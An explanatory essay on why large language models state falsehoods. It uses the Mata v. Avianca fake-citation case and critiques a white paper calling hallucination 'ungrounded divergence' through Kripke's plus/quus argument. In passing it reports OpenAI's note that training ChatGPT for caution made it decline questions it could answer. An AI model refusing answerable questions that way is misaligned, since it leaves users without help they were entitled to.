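# Ungrounded divergence in large language models: whether false output is structural, and how far external sources correct it

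## How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, draft documents and write code, and part of what they output is false. People usually call this hallucination, meaning a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model produces. The word fits poorly because a language model has no perceptions that could go wrong, but people still use it. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short explainer from OpenAI, defines the term in almost the same way. OpenAI also wrote there that GPT-5, its main model at the time, hallucinated much less than earlier ones but had not stopped.

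A language model produces true and false statements by the same process, so explaining the false ones requires explaining how it produces any statement. A New York lawsuit is a good example because the judge documented nearly every step of it.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it before and, as he later testified, assumed it "was like a super search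 engine".

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reviewed the prompts Schwartz had given ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it made general remarks about the treaty without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and more cases, and ChatGPT produced cases. The leading one was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019).

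The citation refers to a 2019 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Its format is correct, but the case does not exist. The reporter citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court decided. The docket number on the opinion belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, an immigrant's suit. The three judges named on the panel are real, but one sits on another circuit. Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then switches without explanation to the complaint of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board in Bangkok.

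The fake *Varghese* opinion also makes subtler errors in citing real cases. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, but the opinion gives the wrong court, year and page for it, and attributes to it a holding on a subject the decision did not address. The opinion gives the correct name and citation for *In re Rimstat*, but that case is unrelated to the point it is cited to support.

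### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the context "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The system picks one word, adds it to the context, and computes new probabilities for the next word. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, while a twelve-word German title in the textbook breaks into 27.

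A language model needs no extra mechanism to answer questions. If the context is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a very probable next token, and "Darwin" is very probable after it, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. The same process handles a request for case law. In legal writing, the probable continuation is a case name, a volume number, "F.3d" and a page number. A model can generate all of these without having anything like an index of decisions.

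### Pretraining

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Developers set the weights in a first stage called pretraining, in which the network works through an enormous but finite body of text (over 15 trillion tokens for that Llama model), mostly web pages, with books and reference works mixed in. At each position the network outputs its probabilities for the next token. The training program then checks which token did come next in the document and computes a penalty, the loss:

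loss = −log p(the token that came next)

If the document continues with "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is about 0.82, using natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", at 0.08, the loss is about 2.5. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. In an earlier draft of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin call this predicting "the true next word", where "true" means that the word comes next in the corpus. The loss measures agreement with the document, so pretraining rewards a correct statement only where the documents are correct.

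A model still learns a good deal by predicting text. To predict the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", a network has to encode something about Virginia Woolf. But some things are much easier to learn this way than others. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes patterns that recur throughout a corpus, such as grammar and spelling, from arbitrary details that appear once or never, such as a private person's birthday. It shows that pretraining pushes a model towards errors about the arbitrary details even if every sentence in the corpus is correct. A model can also repeat mistakes in its corpus. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) set those aside as more predictable and less interesting in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from an MIT lecture.

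A legal citation combines a regular format with arbitrary facts. The format recurs in every brief and judgment, so a network can learn it almost perfectly. But which case appears on page 1339 of volume 925 is as arbitrary as a birthday, and nobody can work it out from other citations. A model that has learned the format well and the particulars badly will generate citations like the one for *Varghese*. This explanation of Schwartz's case is an inference, since OpenAI has not published what its corpus contained, but it fits the errors Castel found, in which real components were wrongly combined in the correct format.

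Pretraining also stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and the weights contain nothing about later events. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

### Post-training

Further training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. Instruction tuning continues next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses and trains the model towards the one marked as better. The newest stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and logic puzzles.

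When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it described a recipe with the first two of these. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative outputs by quality. OpenAI fitted a second model, the reward model, to those rankings, then adjusted ChatGPT to score well with it. The trainers' judgments can favour accuracy. A trainer who looked up a citation, found nothing and ranked that output last would have shifted the weights slightly against similar outputs, but the finished product would still have had no list of cases to consult.

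OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why these were hard to fix. First, during reinforcement learning there was "currently no source of truth". Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Third, the sample conversations misled the model, because the right response depends on what the model knows, but trainers wrote responses based on their own knowledge. If a lawyer demonstrates a good answer by citing a case from memory, the model learns to output a citation whether or not its weights contain one.

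Checkable problems introduce a standard of correctness, at least for tasks with an answer key. But answers are compared with that standard during training, which does little to ensure accuracy on an obscure point of aviation law. Post-training also has the side effect of making models tend to agree with their users, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) describes. Schwartz assumed in his prompts that helpful precedents existed. This probably contributed to the result, though it is unclear how much.

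### Sampling

Once training is over, each answer still requires a choice among tokens. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score *u*, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The symbol τ is the temperature, which the person running the model can set. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. In the textbook's four-word example, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and a temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above, with "all" at 0.44. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Developers generally avoid always picking the most likely token, because the resulting text is generic and repetitive.

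Setting the temperature near zero would prevent some falsehoods, because random sampling can pick a wrong token over a right one that was more probable. But where the weights hold no answer, the most probable token is itself a guess, and lowering the temperature only makes the model repeat it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. At a lower temperature, it would probably have given the same wrong date three times.

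Each token the program draws becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. In a conversation about airlines, an airline is a likely defendant after "Varghese v.", a reporter citation is likely after the case name, and a summary that suits the request is likely after the citation. Nothing compared the citation with a record of real cases before the program displayed it. Before Schwartz typed his question, pretraining had compared tokens with documents, and post-training had compared outputs with trainers' preferences.

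Asking the model again did not add the missing check. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It responded that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases of case law. The model generated this answer from the same weights and by the same process as the citation, without searching either database.

People did check whether the cited cases existed. Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March 2023 that they could not find most of them. The court could not find them either, and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that *Varghese* was not a decision of that court. Schwartz himself had looked for the full text and failed to find it, though the record leaves open whether he did so before the brief was filed. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, had read none of the cases in it. On 22 June 2023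 Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and said the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

### Against the text, against the world

*Varghese* was a false claim about the world, but models also misstate information in their input. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3; other models answered as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which can be found from the prompt alone. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example from summarization, in which a model is given an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and writes that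 the regulator rejected it.

Researchers call errors that contradict the supplied text intrinsic and other errors extrinsic, but they do not all define these terms the same way. Kalai and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or reality. *LLM Hallucinations*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, defines it as a statement that cannot be verified from the source material, though it may well be true. It is clearer to call an output faithful if it is true to the supplied source and factual if it is true of the world.

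An output can easily be faithful without being factual, or the reverse. Suppose someone gives a model the fake *Varghese* opinion and asks for a summary. A summary stating that an airline denied Anish Varghese boarding in Bangkok would be faithful to the opinion but not factual. A response stating that the Eleventh Circuit never decided any such case would be factual, and a lawyer would much prefer it, but it would be unfaithful because nothing in the supplied text supports it.

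A model's setup determines whether it has a supplied text. In closed-book answering, the model works from its weights alone, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz. Kalai and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and named a different university. In open-book answering, the model has documents or a search tool.

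The most common open-book method is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. Software searches a collection, such as the web or a database of judgments, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then predicts its answer from this input, token by token as before.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can be stopped from stating falsehoods. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to persist, with or without web search, as long as models work by next-token prediction. Communications of the ACM reports that Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore used learning theory to argue that hallucinations cannot be eliminated. Kalai and colleagues (2026) deny that hallucination is "an inherent LLM deficiency" and attribute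 it to training objectives and to tests that reward guessing but could be scored differently. It therefore remains open whether stating falsehoods is a defect that developers can remove or a property of systems of this kind, and what an outside source changes if the answer still comes from predicting the next token.

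## What "ungrounded divergence" means

Matthew Armendariz, a business lawyer in El Paso, Texas, proposed replacing the term "hallucination" with "ungrounded divergence" in a white paper, *Ungrounded Divergence*, dated 12 December 2025. He thinks that developers cannot eliminate falsehoods from the output of today's kind of language model. Armendariz is a partner at the firm ScottHulse, where he chairs the AI committee, and has a philosophy degree from Yale. He posted the paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers, and his firm put it on its website. He says that he drafted it with language models, revising and often rewriting their prose, and that the arguments are entirely his own.

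The paper has had very little uptake. Nobody seems to have published a reply, and the firm's July 2026 copy has the same text as the original. The paper reports no experiments, but it is useful because it lays out, premise by premise, a view that other writers state more loosely.

Armendariz defines ungrounded divergence as language model output that is false because the input lies outside "the domain where the learned function has any grounding". The learned function is the statistical mapping from a context to next-token probabilities, which the model learns from a finite body of text and stores in its weights. Armendariz uses "truth" as a lawyer would when asking whether a citation is real, and he takes no side between philosophical theories of truth.

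Under the definition, an output is an ungrounded divergence if it is false, the input lies outside a certain domain, and the output is false because the input lies outside that domain. Armendariz does not define "grounding", and this omission is important.

### The argument

Armendariz borrows his picture of the problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose invented operation "quus" agrees with addition on every sum a person has done so far and departs from it on a new one. The argument that language models must diverge in this way has three premises:

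1. Language models learn from finite data. No corpus covers every possible input, so the learned function extrapolates beyond the cases in the corpus.
2. Language models have no access to truth as a constraint. Training rewards them for predicting the next token, and they cannot check their output against reality.
3. Language models generate output stochastically, so the same input can lead to different answers on different runs.

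Armendariz concludes that any system with these features will produce divergent output on novel inputs, and that neither greater scale nor fine-tuning can eliminate it.

Armendariz seems to intend his conclusion to apply to any system that has the three features, whenever it is built, since he advises readers who hear that a new technique has solved hallucination to ask whether those features remain. He is not quite consistent about this scope. In his introduction he limits the conclusion to current architectures, but later he denies that it is a prediction "that future models might escape". The two statements are compatible if the conclusion depends on the three features rather than on when a system is built.

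The argument depends little on the premise about randomness, since a model that lacks the answer will still guess wrongly at a temperature near zero. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Jakub Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University who also thinks the problem lies in the architecture, considers lowering the temperature and concludes that randomness is not the primary cause. Armendariz himself leaves randomness out of his closing statement, where he calls divergence a "necessary consequence of learning from finite data without access to truth".

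The premise about truth makes one claim about training and another about generation, and developers can change either process without changing the other. Reinforcement learning on problems with an answer key adds a standard of correctness to training, while a search tool adds outside evidence to generation. Armendariz discusses outside evidence at some length and regards it as a partial remedy, but he does not discuss training against an answer key.

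### Rival terms

According to *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026), the word "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision, where researchers used it for distorted or invented objects in generated images. Armendariz makes the usual objection to it, that language models do not perceive anything. Mácha objects that the word invites people to think a model knows the truth and merely misperceives it. He adds that, because hallucinations are rare in people, the word makes what he considers a basic design flaw sound like a marginal bug. He still uses it because everyone else does.

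LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* lists bullshitting, confabulation, delusion and mirage as alternative terms. Mácha mentions "ungrounded generation" and "model divergence" in passing, among terms he finds less cogent, so both halves of Armendariz's phrase were in use at about the same time.

"Confabulation" comes from psychology, where it means filling gaps in a damaged memory with invented memories and believing them. Applied to a language model, the word suggests that false output fills gaps in what the model has learned. Mácha uses it for confident claims that appear nowhere in the training data. He argues that models make these claims because they have no internal representation of propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. In his account, current models represent meaning at the level of tokens, and a single token is neither true nor false. If he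 is right, models trained only on true sentences would still confabulate.

"Bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the word to ChatGPT in 2024. On their account, the cause is that developers train the system to produce plausible text. Mácha accepts the resemblance but points out that a human bullshitter understands what truth is and could choose to respect it. In his view, a language model has no concept of truth to disregard.

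Armendariz's term differs from these because he attributes a false output to the relation between the input and the training data. If he is right, errors should cluster where the data are thin, which can be tested. Indifference to truth would be present in every output, including the true ones, so a user could not tell from it alone which answers to worry about.

### Trying the definition on cases

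*Varghese*, the nonexistent decision that ChatGPT produced for Steven Schwartz, fits the definition best. The citation was false, and training on real judgments could not have supplied a correct page number for it. But the fake opinion also miscited *Zicherman*, a real Supreme Court decision that any large collection of legal text is likely to mention many times.

Kalai and colleagues notice a similar puzzle about books and articles. Authors publicize their work, so a typical title should appear repeatedly in a corpus, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such records less reliably than a database of titles compiled from the same text. If so, models invent some citations even where the training data have good coverage.

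Popular misconceptions are harder for Armendariz's definition to cover. Mácha cites a study of large text collections in which the myth that people use only 10% of their brains occurs much more often than the correct statement. A model that repeats the myth produces a falsehood on a subject its training data cover thoroughly. If grounding means support in the data, the output is grounded and the definition does not apply. If grounding instead means a connection to the truth, the output counts as ungrounded simply because it is false, so the "because" in his definition no longer explains the falsehood.

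Kalai and colleagues (2025) also mention a common alternative definition of hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their results hold under this definition because they assume a training corpus without errors, and a false statement cannot be grounded in such a corpus. Real corpora contain errors, so a real model's output can be false but still grounded in its training data, which makes it a hallucination under one definition and not the other.

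Suppose next that a country has changed its prime minister since a model's knowledge cutoff, and the model names the previous one. The documents in its corpus supported that answer and were correct when people wrote them. Models correctly answer "What is the capital of France?", which is also a question about the present. This counts against a reply Armendariz might make, that every question about the present lies outside the domain because the data stop at the cutoff. The model is wrong about the prime minister because its corpus is fixed, and correcting the answer would take a newer corpus rather than a larger one with the same cutoff. Armendariz describes training corpora as "finite and fixed" in his introduction, but his definition mentions only finite data.

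DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the word was in the prompt, so it was not missing a fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the way language models represent text as tokens rather than letters, and they treat this as a different source of error from arbitrary facts such as birthdays. In one respect, the miscount is the closest of these cases to Kripke's "quus", because counting follows a rule that gives a right answer for every word, and the model has learned something that departs from that rule. But the definition traces the error to where the input lies relative to the training data, and tokenization affects familiar words as well as strange ones.

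A lucky guess raises the opposite problem. If a model with no information about someone's birthday answers "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as Kalai and colleagues calculate in OpenAI's explainer. A correct guess is not ungrounded divergence, because the output is true. But as Armendariz himself insists, the model produced it in the same way as it would have produced a wrong date. Šekrst reports a definition by Dziri and colleagues that covers the lucky guess. It counts a response as a hallucination if the source material cannot fully verify it, even if the response is true. That definition is more useful for judging how far to trust a model, since a correct guess is no better supported than a wrong one.

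Armendariz's term combines two properties that can occur separately. The lucky birthday guess is ungrounded but true, and the brain myth is false despite ample grounding in the data.

In the last case, a model misdescribes a real judicial opinion even though software has retrieved the text and placed it in the input. Armendariz explicitly counts this as ungrounded divergence that retrieval has failed to remove. The term fits awkwardly here, because the input contains everything needed for a correct description and the output is unfaithful to it.

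Armendariz could reply that a long, unfamiliar opinion combined with a specific question is a novel input for which the learned function may have no grounding. This reply is coherent, but it uses "grounding" in two senses. In the definition, a function has grounding because of its training data. When Armendariz recommends "re-grounding" outputs in verified sources, grounding means the support a document gives to a statement. Adding a document to the input provides that support without making the learned function any better at interpreting legal opinions.

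### Finding the edge of the domain

If we can find where the domain of grounding ends only by looking for errors, then it is circular to say that a model errs because an input lies outside that domain.

Armendariz concedes that "we cannot inspect the function to know where it will fail". As a rough guide, he says divergence is more likely on edge cases, new combinations of ideas and specialist questions with sparse precedent, such as points of administrative law or niche decisions of state courts. A lawyer can recognize such questions before seeing the answer, so the claim can be tested, but he gives no measurements to support it.

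Kalai and colleagues show that, in an idealized setting where facts follow no pattern, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. One would expect this clustering of errors among rarely repeated facts from Armendariz's account. It depends on a count that anyone with the corpus could make before testing the model.

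However, most users do not have the corpus, and the count is of little use in the other cases. It does not predict miscounted letters or invented references to works that the corpus mentions often. For the brain myth, a higher count should make the error more likely rather than less.

Unstable answers are another possible sign. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and anyone comparing them could tell, without knowing the right date, that at least two were wrong. But comparing answers would not reveal an error that the model repeats every time, as it might repeat a well-learned myth.

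It seems better to treat grounding as a matter of degree, which depends on the kind of fact and how the model represents it. Dividing inputs into those with "any grounding" and those with none would misclassify the brain myth and the miscounted letter, or leave them unclassified.

### Three claims of inevitability

Writers who call hallucination "structural" or "inevitable" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

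Worst-case inevitability is the claim that for every model there is some question it answers wrongly. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate and strengthen a theorem of this type by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. They prove that acceptable answers can be assigned to questions in such a way that every language model answers infinitely many of them wrongly. The theorem covers anything a computer can compute, so it holds however developers design or train the model.

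Infinitely many failures can still be very rare. Suppose a program draws whole numbers so that 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but together they come up about once in a million draws. Suzuki and colleagues use a similar example to explain how the theorem can be true alongside their own more encouraging result. Given enough correct training examples, drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. The amount of data needed may be enormous, so the result doesn't provide a practical way to build a reliable model. But it means the worst-case theorem cannot explain why a model gets a particular lawyer's citation wrong.

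Statistical inevitability is the claim that a model trained in a given way on finite data must err at some minimum rate on some kinds of question. The result about facts that appear once is an example. It concerns how often models err, but it applies to base models whose probabilities match their training text reasonably well, and post-training can alter that match. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

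Architectural inevitability is the claim that no change of training or incentives can stop a model of this design from stating falsehoods. Armendariz makes this claim when he calls divergence "a consequence of the architecture itself". Mácha also blames the architecture, but he hopes to reduce hallucination by changing it so that a model's basic vectors represent simple propositions. Shao uses "structurally inevitable" more loosely in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, which compares weaknesses in the training data, the training process and the filtering of output to holes in slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through when the holes line up. This is a good reason to expect errors to continue, but it doesn't prove that they must, since developers can reduce the weaknesses.

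Armendariz's three premises are not enough to establish architectural inevitability. A model trained on finite text, with no access to truth and with randomly sampled output, could still respond to every question with some version of "I don't know". It would be useless, but it would never state a falsehood. The argument needs a further premise, that the model gives a definite answer when the input lies outside the domain of grounding. Whether that premise holds depends at least partly on how developers train and test their models.

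Armendariz supports his view by citing the statement in an OpenAI explainer that "accuracy will never reach 100%". Kalai and colleagues then say in the same explainer that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both statements can be true because they use "accuracy" to mean the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model that answered 60% of questions correctly and declined the rest would be 60% accurate and would state nothing false.

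## The argument from rule-following

Armendariz takes his argument from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke presented it as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and admitted that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording. The argument concerns what people mean by their words, and its main example is the word "plus".

### Plus and quus

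Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. In the version recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a "bizarre skeptic" tells her that she should have answered 5, if she wanted to go on using "plus" as she always had. He suggests that she used to mean a different function by it, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, which amounts to this:

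x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 but disputes that "plus", as she used it, stood for the sum. He allows that she remembers perfectly and can inspect every fact about her mind and past behaviour. All her past answers fit both functions, so he asks which of those facts made it true that she meant plus.

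She might say that she had a method in mind: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which differs from counting in some new case, and he can say the same about any further rule she offers to explain "count". Kripke considers about ten kinds of fact that might settle what she meant, and the sceptic rejects them all. If no fact settles it, nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke himself calls "insane and intolerable".

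Armendariz changes the sum to 73 + 37 but makes a mistake. In his footnote, quus differs from plus only when one of the numbers being added is 110 or more. Both 73 and 37 are below 110, so 73 quus 37 is still 110. He seems to have based the limit on the answer instead of the numbers being added. Any limit from 38 to 73 would fix the example, and nothing else in his paper depends on it.

### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

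David Hume asked what reason we have to expect a pattern to continue. Bread has always nourished people, but it does not follow that the next loaf will. Kripke's question is different, although Armendariz writes that Hume had largely asked it first.

Nelson Goodman pointed out that the same observations fit many patterns. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some chosen date and blue afterwards. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that 1,000 green emeralds seem to support the prediction that the next one will be green and the prediction that it will be blue equally well.

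Kripke's question is about meaning, and he used Goodman's word "grue" to show how it differs from Goodman's question, in a passage quoted in *On Kripke’s and Goodman’s Uses of ‘Grue’* (1993). Goodman asks why we don't predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will go on being grue. Kripke's sceptic asks how we know that a speaker did not mean grue by "green" in the past, in which case she should now call the sky "green" and not the grass. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* expresses doubt that this is a new form of scepticism, given that Kripke had read Goodman. The two problems still differ in a way that matters for language models. The next emerald will show which of Goodman's predictions was right, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there was ever a fact about what the speaker meant.

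The case against language models assumes that there are facts their output can get right or wrong. *Varghese* is a false citation only if "a decision of the Eleventh Circuit" has a settled meaning and no such decision exists. If Kripke's sceptical conclusion were accepted, the phrase would have no settled meaning and the citation could not be false. Armendariz recognises this and, in a footnote, sets the sceptical conclusion aside and assumes "some objective fact of the matter" that a model's output captures or misses.

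With that assumption he gives up what is distinctive in Kripke's argument. He is left with underdetermination by data, meaning that many functions fit any finite set of examples, and a model may have learned one that goes wrong elsewhere. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, notes that philosophers have long known that past patterns may continue in many different ways. According to Norton, Goodman added an argument that no theory of induction could ever favour one continuation over another, because the definitions of "grue" and "green" are perfectly symmetrical. Armendariz does not need that stronger claim, but the older point shows only that a model could learn the wrong function, and he concludes that it must.

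Hume's problem of induction does come up in practice. When a model outputs the name of a prime minister who left office after its corpus was collected, it has learned the right pattern from the corpus, but the pattern no longer holds.

Armendariz also considers the objection that Kripke was writing about people, and that language models may not follow rules in any robust sense. He thinks this strengthens his case, because a system with no grasp of meaning has nothing to constrain its output when its learned patterns no longer apply. This doesn't follow, since a pocket calculator also has no grasp of meaning but adds more reliably than most people.

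### Objections and replies

Data alone never determine which function a learner acquires. A program that stores a hundred sums and returns 5 for anything new fits those sums perfectly, and so does a program that adds column by column, but only the second is also right about every other sum. Researchers call a learner's built-in preferences among such functions its inductive biases. If a network's biases favour plus, it does not matter that quus also fits the data.

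The philosopher David Lewis answered Kripke along similar lines. He held that to add is to carry on as before when the numbers get big, while following quus is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition needs an "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that speakers know what they mean without first comparing how natural the alternatives are. This may be a problem for a theory of meaning, but it isn't one for a network, which only has to end up with the right function.

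*Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the importance of bias most clearly, because one version of its proof assumes a learner that has none. The paper argues that language models cannot learn the full meaning of "every". It imagines a model that has learned to judge whether "Every object is blue" holds for lists of n objects and must now judge longer lists. In this version, the model starts out treating all hypotheses as equally likely. With m further objects, each blue or not, a list can continue in 2^m ways, and the first n objects do not favour any of them, so what the model learned from short lists does not help it judge long ones. But a learner without bias could not learn addition either, or anything else that goes beyond its examples. Another version assumes that the probability of a string keeps falling as the string grows, until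 it drops below any fixed threshold. A long string can be improbable simply because it is long, so this is weak evidence of a failure to understand "every".

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models in much more detail than Armendariz does, and addresses the objection about bias. Transformers are Turing complete, which means roughly that someone could set one up to carry out any computation. Barman and colleagues reply that this does not show that a transformer will learn the right rule from examples. They are right, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

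Barman and colleagues are less convincing about "learning in the limit". A learner could assume that every number in a sequence is positive and change its answer once, if a negative number turns up. It would eventually settle on the right answer, however long the sequence. They object that this assumes the words keep the same meaning as the sequence grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. Someone who has set the sceptic aside, as Armendariz has, cannot use that objection.

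A different reply to Kripke holds that what a speaker means depends on how she is disposed to answer, including in cases she will never meet. The sceptic points out that her dispositions are limited too, because some numbers are too long for any human brain. Simon Blackburn compared the speaker to a glass, which is fragile on Alpha Centauri even if nobody can get it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, while the speaker might need a brain the size of the universe. The reply also has trouble accounting for mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he has correctly computed some other function.

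A language model's dispositions are unusually definite, since its weights fix the probability of every possible next token for any input it can take, but they still don't determine which outputs are mistakes. If we define the model's rule by its outputs, it followed that rule perfectly when it generated the *Varghese* citation. To call the citation an error, we need a standard from outside the model, in this case the record of decided cases.

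Kripke's own answer also depends on something outside the individual. In his view, we are entitled to say that someone means plus when her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and other people correct her when they don't. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, likewise treat a symbol as the expression of a social norm, which a machine would have to learn partly by dealing with other users of the language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are also finite, so the whole community might be following a quus-like rule. That possibility doesn't prevent lawyers from checking whether a case exists, because they have agreed ways of finding out. Armendariz relies on those when he declines to argue about the nature of truth.

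Models get less of this correction than people do. Barman and colleagues observe that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This is accurate about testing but omits post-training, in which people mark a model's outputs as better or worse. That correction stops when training ends. Judge Castel's sanctions, for example, gave Steven Schwartz a reason to work differently but did not change ChatGPT's weights.

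The most damaging objection to Armendariz's argument is that it proves too much, because people learn from finite data too. Kripke wrote his argument about a human being, who says in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". If finite examples guarantee divergence, they guarantee it in judges, law librarians and everyone who has learned to add. In a weak sense they do, since everyone is sometimes wrong about something new. But nobody concludes that human error cannot be corrected, or that a careful lawyer is bound to invent cases.

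Armendariz could reply that people, unlike models, can check their answers against the world. That is reasonable, but the argument would then depend mainly on the premise that models have no access to truth, rather than on finite data, and the example of plus and quus would add very little to it. The questions would be how much checking a model can do, and whether training can make it decline to answer when it has not checked.

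### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues tested whether models that learn addition from examples can also add longer numbers than those in the examples. They trained several small models, typically on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a set length. They then tested each model on numbers within that limit, one or two digits over it, and three or four digits over it. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

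| Model and longest trained number | Training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | plain text | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | added number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | plain text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
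| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | added number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The plain-text rows look a lot like quus. The Llama model adds numbers of up to 15 digits correctly about 94% of the time but almost never adds 16- or 17-digit numbers correctly, although the rule for addition is the same.

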